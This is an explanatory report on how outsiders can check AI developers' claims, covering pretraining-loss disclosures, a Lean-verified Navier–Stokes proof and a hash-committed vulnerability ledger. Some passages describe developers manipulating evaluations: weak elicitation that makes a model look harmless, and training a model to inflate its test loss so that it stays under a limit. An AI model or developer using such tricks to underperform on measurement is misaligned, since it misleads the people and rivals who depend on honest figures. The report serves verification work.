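Two audits from 2026 suggest that most published claims leave out something a tester would need. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether outsiders could validate them using only the information released with them. On a six-field rubric, 21% were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

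Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards (the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a standard set of tests run at Stanford. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims were less well supported than the claims overall, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

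The two headline figures measure different things, since a claim can be well supported in a document and still be impossible for an outsider to rerun. Neither audit estimates how many claims are false. Chaudhury describes the smaller audit as a proof of concept, and with 61 claims, the margin of error on its 21% figure is about ten percentage points. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, which is almost exactly what the simple formula gives for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and one careless author can weaken every claim in a document, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Both audits also depend on the auditor's judgement of what counts as enough detail.

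Longer documents would not necessarily help. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score how completely developers had documented 50 models, and gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%. But a document can have an entry under every heading and still omit the prompt or the number of attempts. *EvalCards* (2025) found that developers often publish a benchmark's name and score without saying what ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

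### Why "cannot" is harder to prove than "can"

A good score shows that a model has at least that much ability, provided that it had not seen the answers in training. A poor score may underestimate the model's ability, because better elicitation might raise it. Someone who tested o3-mini only at low reasoning effort would have concluded that it failed half of the AIME problems, although it could solve most of them at a higher setting.

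Repeated failures rule out less than one might expect. If a model fails a task 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone else who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough for a task such as breaking into a computer system, where the attacker can see at once which attempt worked. And the 1% limit applies only to the prompts and tools that the tester used.

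A developer that wants to claim "our model cannot do this" can make the claim testable by instead describing its attempts to get the model to do it. It might state that four specialists with full access to the model spent three weeks on the task, list the tools they used, and report that none of their 300 attempts succeeded. Others can then repeat those attempts or improve on them. The developer should also give evidence that the specialists tried hard, since weak elicitation is an easy way to make a model look harmless.

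A superlative such as "leading performance" also contains a negative claim, that no other model does better, even an unreleased one. Interconnects described Grok 3 as state of the art among available models, but noted that OpenAI had already announced higher scores for its unreleased o3. Whoever makes the claim can avoid this problem by naming the models they compared.

The claim "We have nothing stronger" is even harder to test, because it covers everything the company owns, and no test of a released model can settle it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe how inspectors handle the same problem between states. Inspectors start with a declared list of sites and activities, check the specific statements in it, and look separately for anything missing from it.

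They can also account for a scarce input, computing power. Training a strong model takes a lot of it, so if a developer has 100,000 chips and can show what 92,000 of them did all year, any secret model was trained on at most the other 8,000. Harack and colleagues caution that this works only if the inspectors know about all the chips. The developer's rivals would also have to judge how strong a model 8,000 chips could produce, and that estimate becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

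## Figures that only the developer can measure

When a developer reports an unreleased model's score on a private test, outsiders have neither the model nor the questions needed to check it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the "pretraining loss" of the company's main models since GPT-3.5, including one still internal. OpenAI had measured them all on a sample of its own private code. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, which would require rivals to believe each other's figures. Developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

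### What the number measures

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

To calculate a model's loss, the developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is *L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ). Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". Lower values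 are better for both.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.77, and its perplexity is 2.15. The model was roughly as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Their perplexities are therefore 2.47 and 2.40. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and in those terms GPT-4.5 could store the same code in about 3% less space.

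OpenAI had a good reason to test on private code. Public text tends to end up in training data, and a model that has already seen a test gets a misleadingly low loss. A page of notes titled *GPT 4.5* quotes an earlier remark from OpenAI that its codebase makes "a very good held out" test because the company knows the code "is not out there". But only OpenAI can check that its models have not trained on the code.

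### A sharp turn in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluator METR. They fitted one straight line to the models released from 2022 to early 2026 and another to the models released since then, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year along the first line and by about 14% a year along the second.

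The factor of seven is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year of releases. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from about four to about ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted to using only a small amount of test data. It also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If two models predict a file equally well, the negative logarithms might add up to 900 for each. The model whose tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens would then have a loss of 0.90, while the one whose tokenizer cuts it into 900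 longer tokens would have a loss of 1.00. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, but the switch came in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a turn in 2026.

If the turn is real, it may still have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the turn, the company's president described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up on postponed progress, and the steep trend may not last. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger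 training runs.

### Anthropic's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response of 4 December, published the company's loss curve and assessed the merits of the measure. Each company had used its own code, so the two companies' figures are on different scales and readers can compare only the slopes. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

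Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives oaoage's figures for four OpenAI models, including their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Perplexity is calculated from the loss.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
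|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. A rival that knew only the loss of an unreleased model could therefore badly misjudge what the model can do.

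Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number by changing its training data or the format of the test. For example, a developer that wanted a lower loss on its own code could add similar code to its training data, without improving the model much at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) ran into the same problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models on different collections of text. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset was not a fair way to compare these models, and used ordinary benchmarks instead.

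A developer under a limit might want its model to have a higher loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, however capable it is. That would be obvious, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a symbol makes up 1% of the test, and the developer trains the model to give it a thousandth of its proper probability. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. At the pace before 2026, OpenAI's loss took three years to fall by that much. The developer could undo the change in later training.

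The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

### What outsiders can still check

An outsider can first check whether the figures are consistent with each other and with public information. OpenAI's figures do quite well on this check. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o and has a lower loss, as expected. The loss of o1 matches that of GPT-4o, which makes sense if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. According to *GPT 4.5*, people at OpenAI were already joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (the monorepo is the company's codebase), so the company did not pick this test in November 2026 to get a flattering chart.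 These checks would catch a careless forgery, but anyone inventing a curve could use the same public information to make it fit.

Public measures of capability give a more independent but confusing comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four of them and found that three began improving two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, so benchmark scores and loss can improve at different times. That may well be right, but if loss and capability can diverge this much in both directions, the public indexes can't be used to confirm or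 refute OpenAI's figures.

Releasing a model gives outsiders only a limited check on its published loss. Customers get the finished model, after reinforcement learning, while the published loss describes an earlier version that the developer does not normally sell. To judge whether the finished model is as strong as its loss suggests, they need a rule linking the two. Ivanov estimated one from 19 open-weight reasoning models, using the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date to predict Epoch AI's index. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), but scores at the same loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0) because developers kept improving the later stages of training. If a closed model scored five points below the prediction, its developer could reasonably say that its reinforcement learning had gone less well than other developers'.

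A shared test set would solve more of the problem, and Ivanov's work shows that one is practical. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The choice of text made little difference to the main result, which eases the worry that OpenAI's figures are about code alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models on the same fresh text and reported the loss per character, outsiders could compare the levels of loss as well as the slopes. Each company would still report its own result but would find it harder to choose a favourable test.

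An evaluator could go further and repeat the measurement by running the pretrained models on the test code, both of which could stay on the developer's computers. Confirming that the models had never trained on that code would be harder, because the evaluator would have to search the training data. A cryptographic proof of the score might one day replace the evaluator, but it would not show whether the models had trained on the test code. Anthropic intends to let embedded evaluators from several organisations carry out checks of this general kind. They would monitor figures like those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power.

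The public may not see much of what those evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, and METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Confirming a loss figure that a company has already published should be easier, because the evaluator would reveal little more than whether the figure is correct.

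### What happens to a developer that lies

American securities law forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Regulators have used securities laws against "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's AI to investors or clients. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a combined $400,000 over claims about AI that the SEC said were false. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC said that most of the orders had needed human help, but it did not fine the company. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI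 completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

These cases were about whether the technology existed or worked without people, which former workers can testify about. A false loss figure would be harder to discover. But in a lawsuit, a precise number would be easier to challenge than a phrase like "generational leap", which a court might dismiss as salesmanship, and the court could order the company to hand over its test records.

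The law is weaker in other respects. An investor who sues has to show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly, and that the lie caused a financial loss. A rival that wasted a year because of a false figure generally has no claim under these rules unless it traded the company's securities. A developer might also measure its models on ten samples of code and publish only the steepest curve. Every published number would be accurate, so an investor's lawyer would have to argue that leaving out the other nine curves made the chart misleading. Lawsuits by American investors are even less of a threat to a state's own AI programme.

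A company that lies about its pretraining loss may never be exposed, and its reputation suffers only if it is. If a model with an impressive reported loss turns out to be mediocre, the developer can blame the later stages of training, as in Ivanov's case, and sometimes that explanation will be true.

Employees may be a stronger check, because they know the real numbers and often move to competitors, but this depends on how many of them would notice a false chart. If 200 people would recognise one and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did so. With five such people, the chance would be 5%. The joke about the monorepo suggests that a fair number of OpenAI's researchers know its loss figures, so inventing them outright would be risky. Far fewer may know how the company chose the test sample or whether it adjusted for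 tokenizers. Employees also often own shares that would lose value if the truth came out, and few would risk their careers over a debatable choice of test data.

### Whether the cost of publishing makes the figures credible

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for doing so "at a real cost to itself". Publication is not a costly signal that the figures are true, however, because it harms an honest developer more than a dishonest one. True figures help rivals see how fast the developer is improving and which stage of training is producing the gains, while invented figures reveal nothing true and may even mislead rivals.

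The disclosure is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions. If the figures are accurate, the company gave up useful information to promote common limits, which suggests that it takes the idea fairly seriously. This evidence is somewhat weaker because a steep curve also impresses investors and recruits.

A binding limit would do more for credibility. Without one, a low loss makes a developer look strong, so rivals should mainly suspect that a published figure is too low. Under a limit, a low loss would bring the developer closer to having to stop, so rivals should worry more about tricks that raise the figure. If a developer kept reporting a steep fall in loss as it neared the limit, it would be giving evidence against its own interest, and rivals would have more reason to believe it than they do now.

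## Showing results instead of the model

Outsiders need both the model and the test text to check a loss figure, but they can check some of what a model produces without either. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos had found flaws in widely used software. OpenAI could publish its whole result, but Anthropic could not because attackers could still have used most of the flaws. For some of these, Anthropic published only a coded fingerprint that it could later match to a full description.

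### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B assert that flows with no outside force stay smooth, A in unbounded space and B in a space that repeats periodically. C and D assert that blow-up can happen in those two settings when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

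OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved C and D. The agents were copies of the model that worked in parallel and sent each other messages. They constructed a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI published the argument as a paper and as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

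An author using Lean writes each definition, theorem and proof as code. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. Lean has a placeholder called *sorry* that lets an author leave a gap, but anyone can list the gaps and axioms on which a finished theorem depends. OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, holds the code and gives two commands that download the supporting library and run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that readers no longer have to take the company's word for the mathematics. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version in 17 hours, but the check doesn't depend on who wrote it.

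### What a person still has to read

Lean verifies that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the crucial step left to humans. For example, if OpenAI's code had omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much easier statement. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced blow-ups in related equations with badly behaved forces.

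Such mistakes are common enough to worry about. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal versions of the seven Clay problems, lists several that reviewers found in its own code. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was true only because none of the objects it covered contained any points. The statement of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, treated every problem as having easily checked answers. Proving that the two classes differ would then have been easy, but it would not have settled the real problem.

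Proving in Lean that at least one of the Navier–Stokes statements A, B, C and D is true requires no fluid dynamics, though it sounds like a solution. If A is false, then some flow with no outside force blows up, which makes C true because C allows any smooth force, including zero. The prize is for proving a particular one of the four. In a January 2026 discussion among members of the Lean prover community (2026), one participant looked into an earlier claim to have solved Navier–Stokes and recalled that the formal statement behind it came from a mostly AI-generated repository with "lots of issues".

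Checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. OpenAI's repository summarises each of its two Navier–Stokes theorems in a sentence, and an expert can compare those sentences and the definitions they rely on with the official problem. The repository also includes instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof matches a statement in a separate file, so a sceptic can write the statement and take only the proof from OpenAI.

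Even a faithful statement can disappoint specialists. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that most experts had been thinking about fluids with no outside force. OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived force, and three mathematicians soon showed that its blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled", but not the main problem. The main problem stayed open until 20 November, when Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in a post that month. To understand in September what OpenAI's model had achieved, people therefore needed to know how much C mattered as well as that it was true.

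### From the theorem to the model

OpenAI solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years, regardless of how much of the work its agents did. The rest of the capability claim depends on OpenAI's account of how its agents worked, which Lean cannot check.

That account includes a good deal of human steering. Staff gave the proving statements (A and B) and the disproving ones (C and D) to separate groups of agents. They also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. When nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and partway through they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The result came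 from a model and a skilled research team working together, but a rival that heard only "88 hours, 10,000 agents" might think the model had worked alone.

The agents could also build on earlier work. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, which combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. The remaining step was to do this with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. Finishing a promising programme that experts had not finished takes remarkable ability, but a different one from inventing the programme.

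The cost matters to a rival too, since a feat that costs $5 million is harder to repeat every day than one that costs $500. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Outsiders can roughly check this figure. OpenAI reported about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems it tried, and the software developer Simon Willison calculated that these would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at that price. This fits the executives' figure, but the token counts also come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company knows what its internal model costs to run.

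The theorem is least informative about how often the system fails. OpenAI began with the six Clay problems still open and a few other important ones, and in that first effort it announced a solution to one of the six. It took agents away from the other five before those problems had a full trial, so the success rate is not quite one in six. It also named one success from a set of easier problems without giving the size of the set. Solving a problem this hard is impressive however many other attempts failed, so selective reporting does little to weaken the claim about what the system can do at its best. But a competitor learns much less about whether the model will solve the competitor's own next research problem.

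### The dispute over its origins

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had published three related results, including blow-up for the Euler equations under a smooth force. They too built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and used AI models, including OpenAI's. Both teams treated Lean as the standard of proof. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, on a modified form of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check had not finished.

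Buckmaster objected to how OpenAI came to work on the problem. He said word of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI before it started, almost nobody else he knew of was attacking the problem through a smooth force, and the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. He also said OpenAI at first described the human input as very small, and a fuller picture emerged only during a call. But he said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data.

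OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It pointed out that the two sides' proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result, unlike theirs, has no outside force. It recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and offered to show them its prompts. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had since ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months.

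The shared route is weaker evidence of copying because C and D are in the official problem and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. The differences between the proofs are also evidence against copying, though the model could still have absorbed a hint in training. OpenAI holds the records that could settle the matter, which are the training data and the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while working on Navier–Stokes. The answer affects the capability claim as well as the credit. If the model had learned a key idea from someone's unpublished draft, its achievement would be smaller, and it might do worse on a problem without such a draft.

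Buckmaster and Alpöge could have protected part of their claim without publishing any mathematics. They had a Lean-verified proof of their Euler result by 22 August. If they had publicly posted a fingerprint of the file that day, they could later have proved that they had the proof by then, though not whether anyone at OpenAI had seen it.

### Committing to a secret

Anthropic used such fingerprints when it announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Previously unknown flaws can't have been in the model's training data, and a program that triggers the crash lets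 anyone with the same software confirm the result. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic could describe the OpenBSD flaw because the project had fixed it. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published 15 hash commitments.

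A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Changing one comma changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. To make a hash commitment, a claimant publishes the string now and the text later. Anyone can then run the text through the same function and check that the result matches the published string. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that until the claimant publishes the text, the committed files "could be empty".

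In May Anthropic opened a public ledger that extends the method to the flaws its models find in open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read. According to Anthropic (2026), each entry goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a standard format with sorted headings and no spare spaces, since a stray space would change the hash. The document covers the project, the exact version and location of the code, the type of flaw, the severity ratings, a technical description and the steps that reproduce the problem. It also contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic marks anything it doesn't yet know as empty.
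2. It runs the document through a function called SHA-3-512, which gives a string of 512 bits, and lists the string in the ledger with a date.
3. Once it has reported the flaw to the maintainers, the people who look after the software, it adds the entry's status, severity and discovery date.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Anthropic's policy is normally to give maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The company has not always kept to this schedule. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that ten entries had gone more than 90 days without being revealed.

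To swap the text later, Anthropic would need two documents with the same hash. No shortcut is known for finding such a pair. Brute force would take about 2¹¹² attempts for April's 224-bit hashes, or roughly 160,000 years at a billion trillion attempts a second, and about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for the ledger's longer hashes. Anthropic therefore can't quietly lower a severity rating that turned out to be embarrassing. If an outside firm revises its rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the original.

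A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. If an entry recorded only the project, the type of flaw and the severity, then 680 projects, 20 types and four levels of severity would give 54,400 possible texts. An attacker could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched. The sentence "our model solved 83 of 100 problems" would be even easier to guess, because the score has only 101 possible values. To prevent such guessing, a developer can add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep the number secret until the text is revealed. With 128 random bits, an attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ numbers for every guess at the text.

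Anthropic's list of hashed fields does not include a random number. Its entries normally contain a detailed description and the hash of a demonstration program, which would be very hard to guess exactly. An entry with most of its fields empty would be easier to guess. Each finding's identifier ends in eight letters and digits, which would make guessing harder if Anthropic chooses them at random, but a computer can try the few trillion possible combinations fairly quickly. Anyone who uses the scheme for shorter claims should add a random number.

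### What the date proves

When the ledger opened, Anthropic wrote that it would make it possible to prove that a finding existed and when it was committed. Anthropic can prove the finding existed by revealing the document, but it can prove the date only as far back as the day outsiders could see the hash. By November, Anthropic (2026) had added a warning that "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

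The gap between an entry's date and its publication can be long. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic left the ledger unchanged from 22 May until about the start of September and then added entries in bulk. If an entry dated June first appeared in September, and the maintainers published a patch in July, the hash can't show that Claude found the flaw before the patch made it public. This matters because Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may well have found all 18 independently, but outsiders need an earlier public hash to be sure.

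Anthropic could fix the problem with little effort by posting a single hash of the whole ledger somewhere it doesn't control each time it adds entries. The day after the ledger opened, Coopersmith (2026) sent a summary, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, to a public security mailing list, noting that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and listed up to 1,611 entries. That message establishes the ledger's size on 23 May but not its contents. If it had included a hash of the full list, it would have dated every entry on the list.

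### Why the counts differ

Anthropic publishes totals alongside the ledger. The table gives those for 2 November 2026, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. That rate can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the programme prioritises critical and high-severity flaws, so the reviewed sample is not random. Only 1,862 of the reported findings went through a firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers without the same independent check. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic has too few people to validate everything its models find.

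A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217 and called it a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Garrity wrote this analysis too. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the lower figure to a wider audience.

Both numbers come from Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) worked out in *Glasswing* that 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 45-day wait after a patch could explain part of the gap if Anthropic changes the status only when it reveals an entry, but it probably can't explain all of it. At the start of September, Anthropic already counted 421 patched flaws,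 while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Most of those 421 should have passed the 45 days by November, yet the ledger's figure had risen by only 15. Until Anthropic reconciles the two numbers, outsiders can check the 217 entry by entry but have to trust the company for the 629.

VulnCheck also described 7,349 findings as "made public", which is misleading in Anthropic's favour because most of those ledger entries reveal little more than a hash. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, while the findings in Anthropic's ledger account for 230. VulnCheck's count is higher because it also searches other public records. Cornelißen adds that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products with Mythos.

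The number of patches is a poor measure of the model's ability, because it depends on how much time maintainers have, and many are volunteers. But each patch is good evidence that the flaw it fixes is real, because maintainers, unlike the security firms Anthropic engages, don't work for Anthropic and have good reason to dismiss a false alarm. Maintainers have also judged Claude's findings more harshly than the contractors did. In April the contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating 89% of the time. In September Garrity found that, among findings maintainers had also rated, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.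 These results support the claim that Claude finds real flaws in large numbers, but weaken the claim about how serious they are.

### Guesses, withdrawals and spot checks

A claimant can abuse hash commitments without breaking the hash. For example, a forecaster who wants to appear to predict ten coin tosses can publish a hash of each of the 1,024 possible sequences, wait for the tosses, and reveal only the sequence that turned out to be right. Anyone who can still see the other 1,023 hashes will recognise the trick, so the forecaster needs to hide them. A developer could similarly commit to thousands of speculative software flaws and reveal only those that somebody else later confirms.

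For this reason, entries must never disappear, and readers should count the unopened ones as well as the successes. Under its rules, Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn and duplicate entries rather than deleting them. But Anthropic hosts the ledger, so outsiders should keep their own copies.

VulnCheck found 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,654 duplicates, which together make up 28% of the ledger. Not all of these are mistakes about the software. For example, Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edited version gets a new hash. Anthropic counts a flaw as a duplicate if its own models found it twice, and as withdrawn if somebody else had already reported it. The jump in duplicates, from two in September, therefore shows that Anthropic had been overstating its totals, and it lowered three of them in November as a result. VulnCheck misread the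 jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Subtracting both groups from the 7,349 entries leaves about 5,276, which is close to the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported. Findings still waiting to be reported probably account for most of the difference.

The entries Anthropic has opened are not a fair sample of the ledger, because Anthropic tends to open entries sooner when maintainers fix the flaws quickly. A spot check would be more informative. After Anthropic has published the hashes, a checker picks entries at random, and Anthropic has to open them, in confidence if the flaws are still unpatched. The checker confirms that each document matches its hash, then runs the demonstration program on the stated version of the code. If a share *f* of all entries is false, the chance that *n* random openings all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 10% false entries and 30 openings,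 that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

| Share of false entries | Chance that 30 openings all pass | Openings needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |

The size of the ledger hardly matters, so opening 30 entries tests a ledger of 7,000 almost as well as it tests one of 700. The choice of entries should come from something neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw, because if Anthropic could predict which entries the checker would pick, it could make sure that those were sound.

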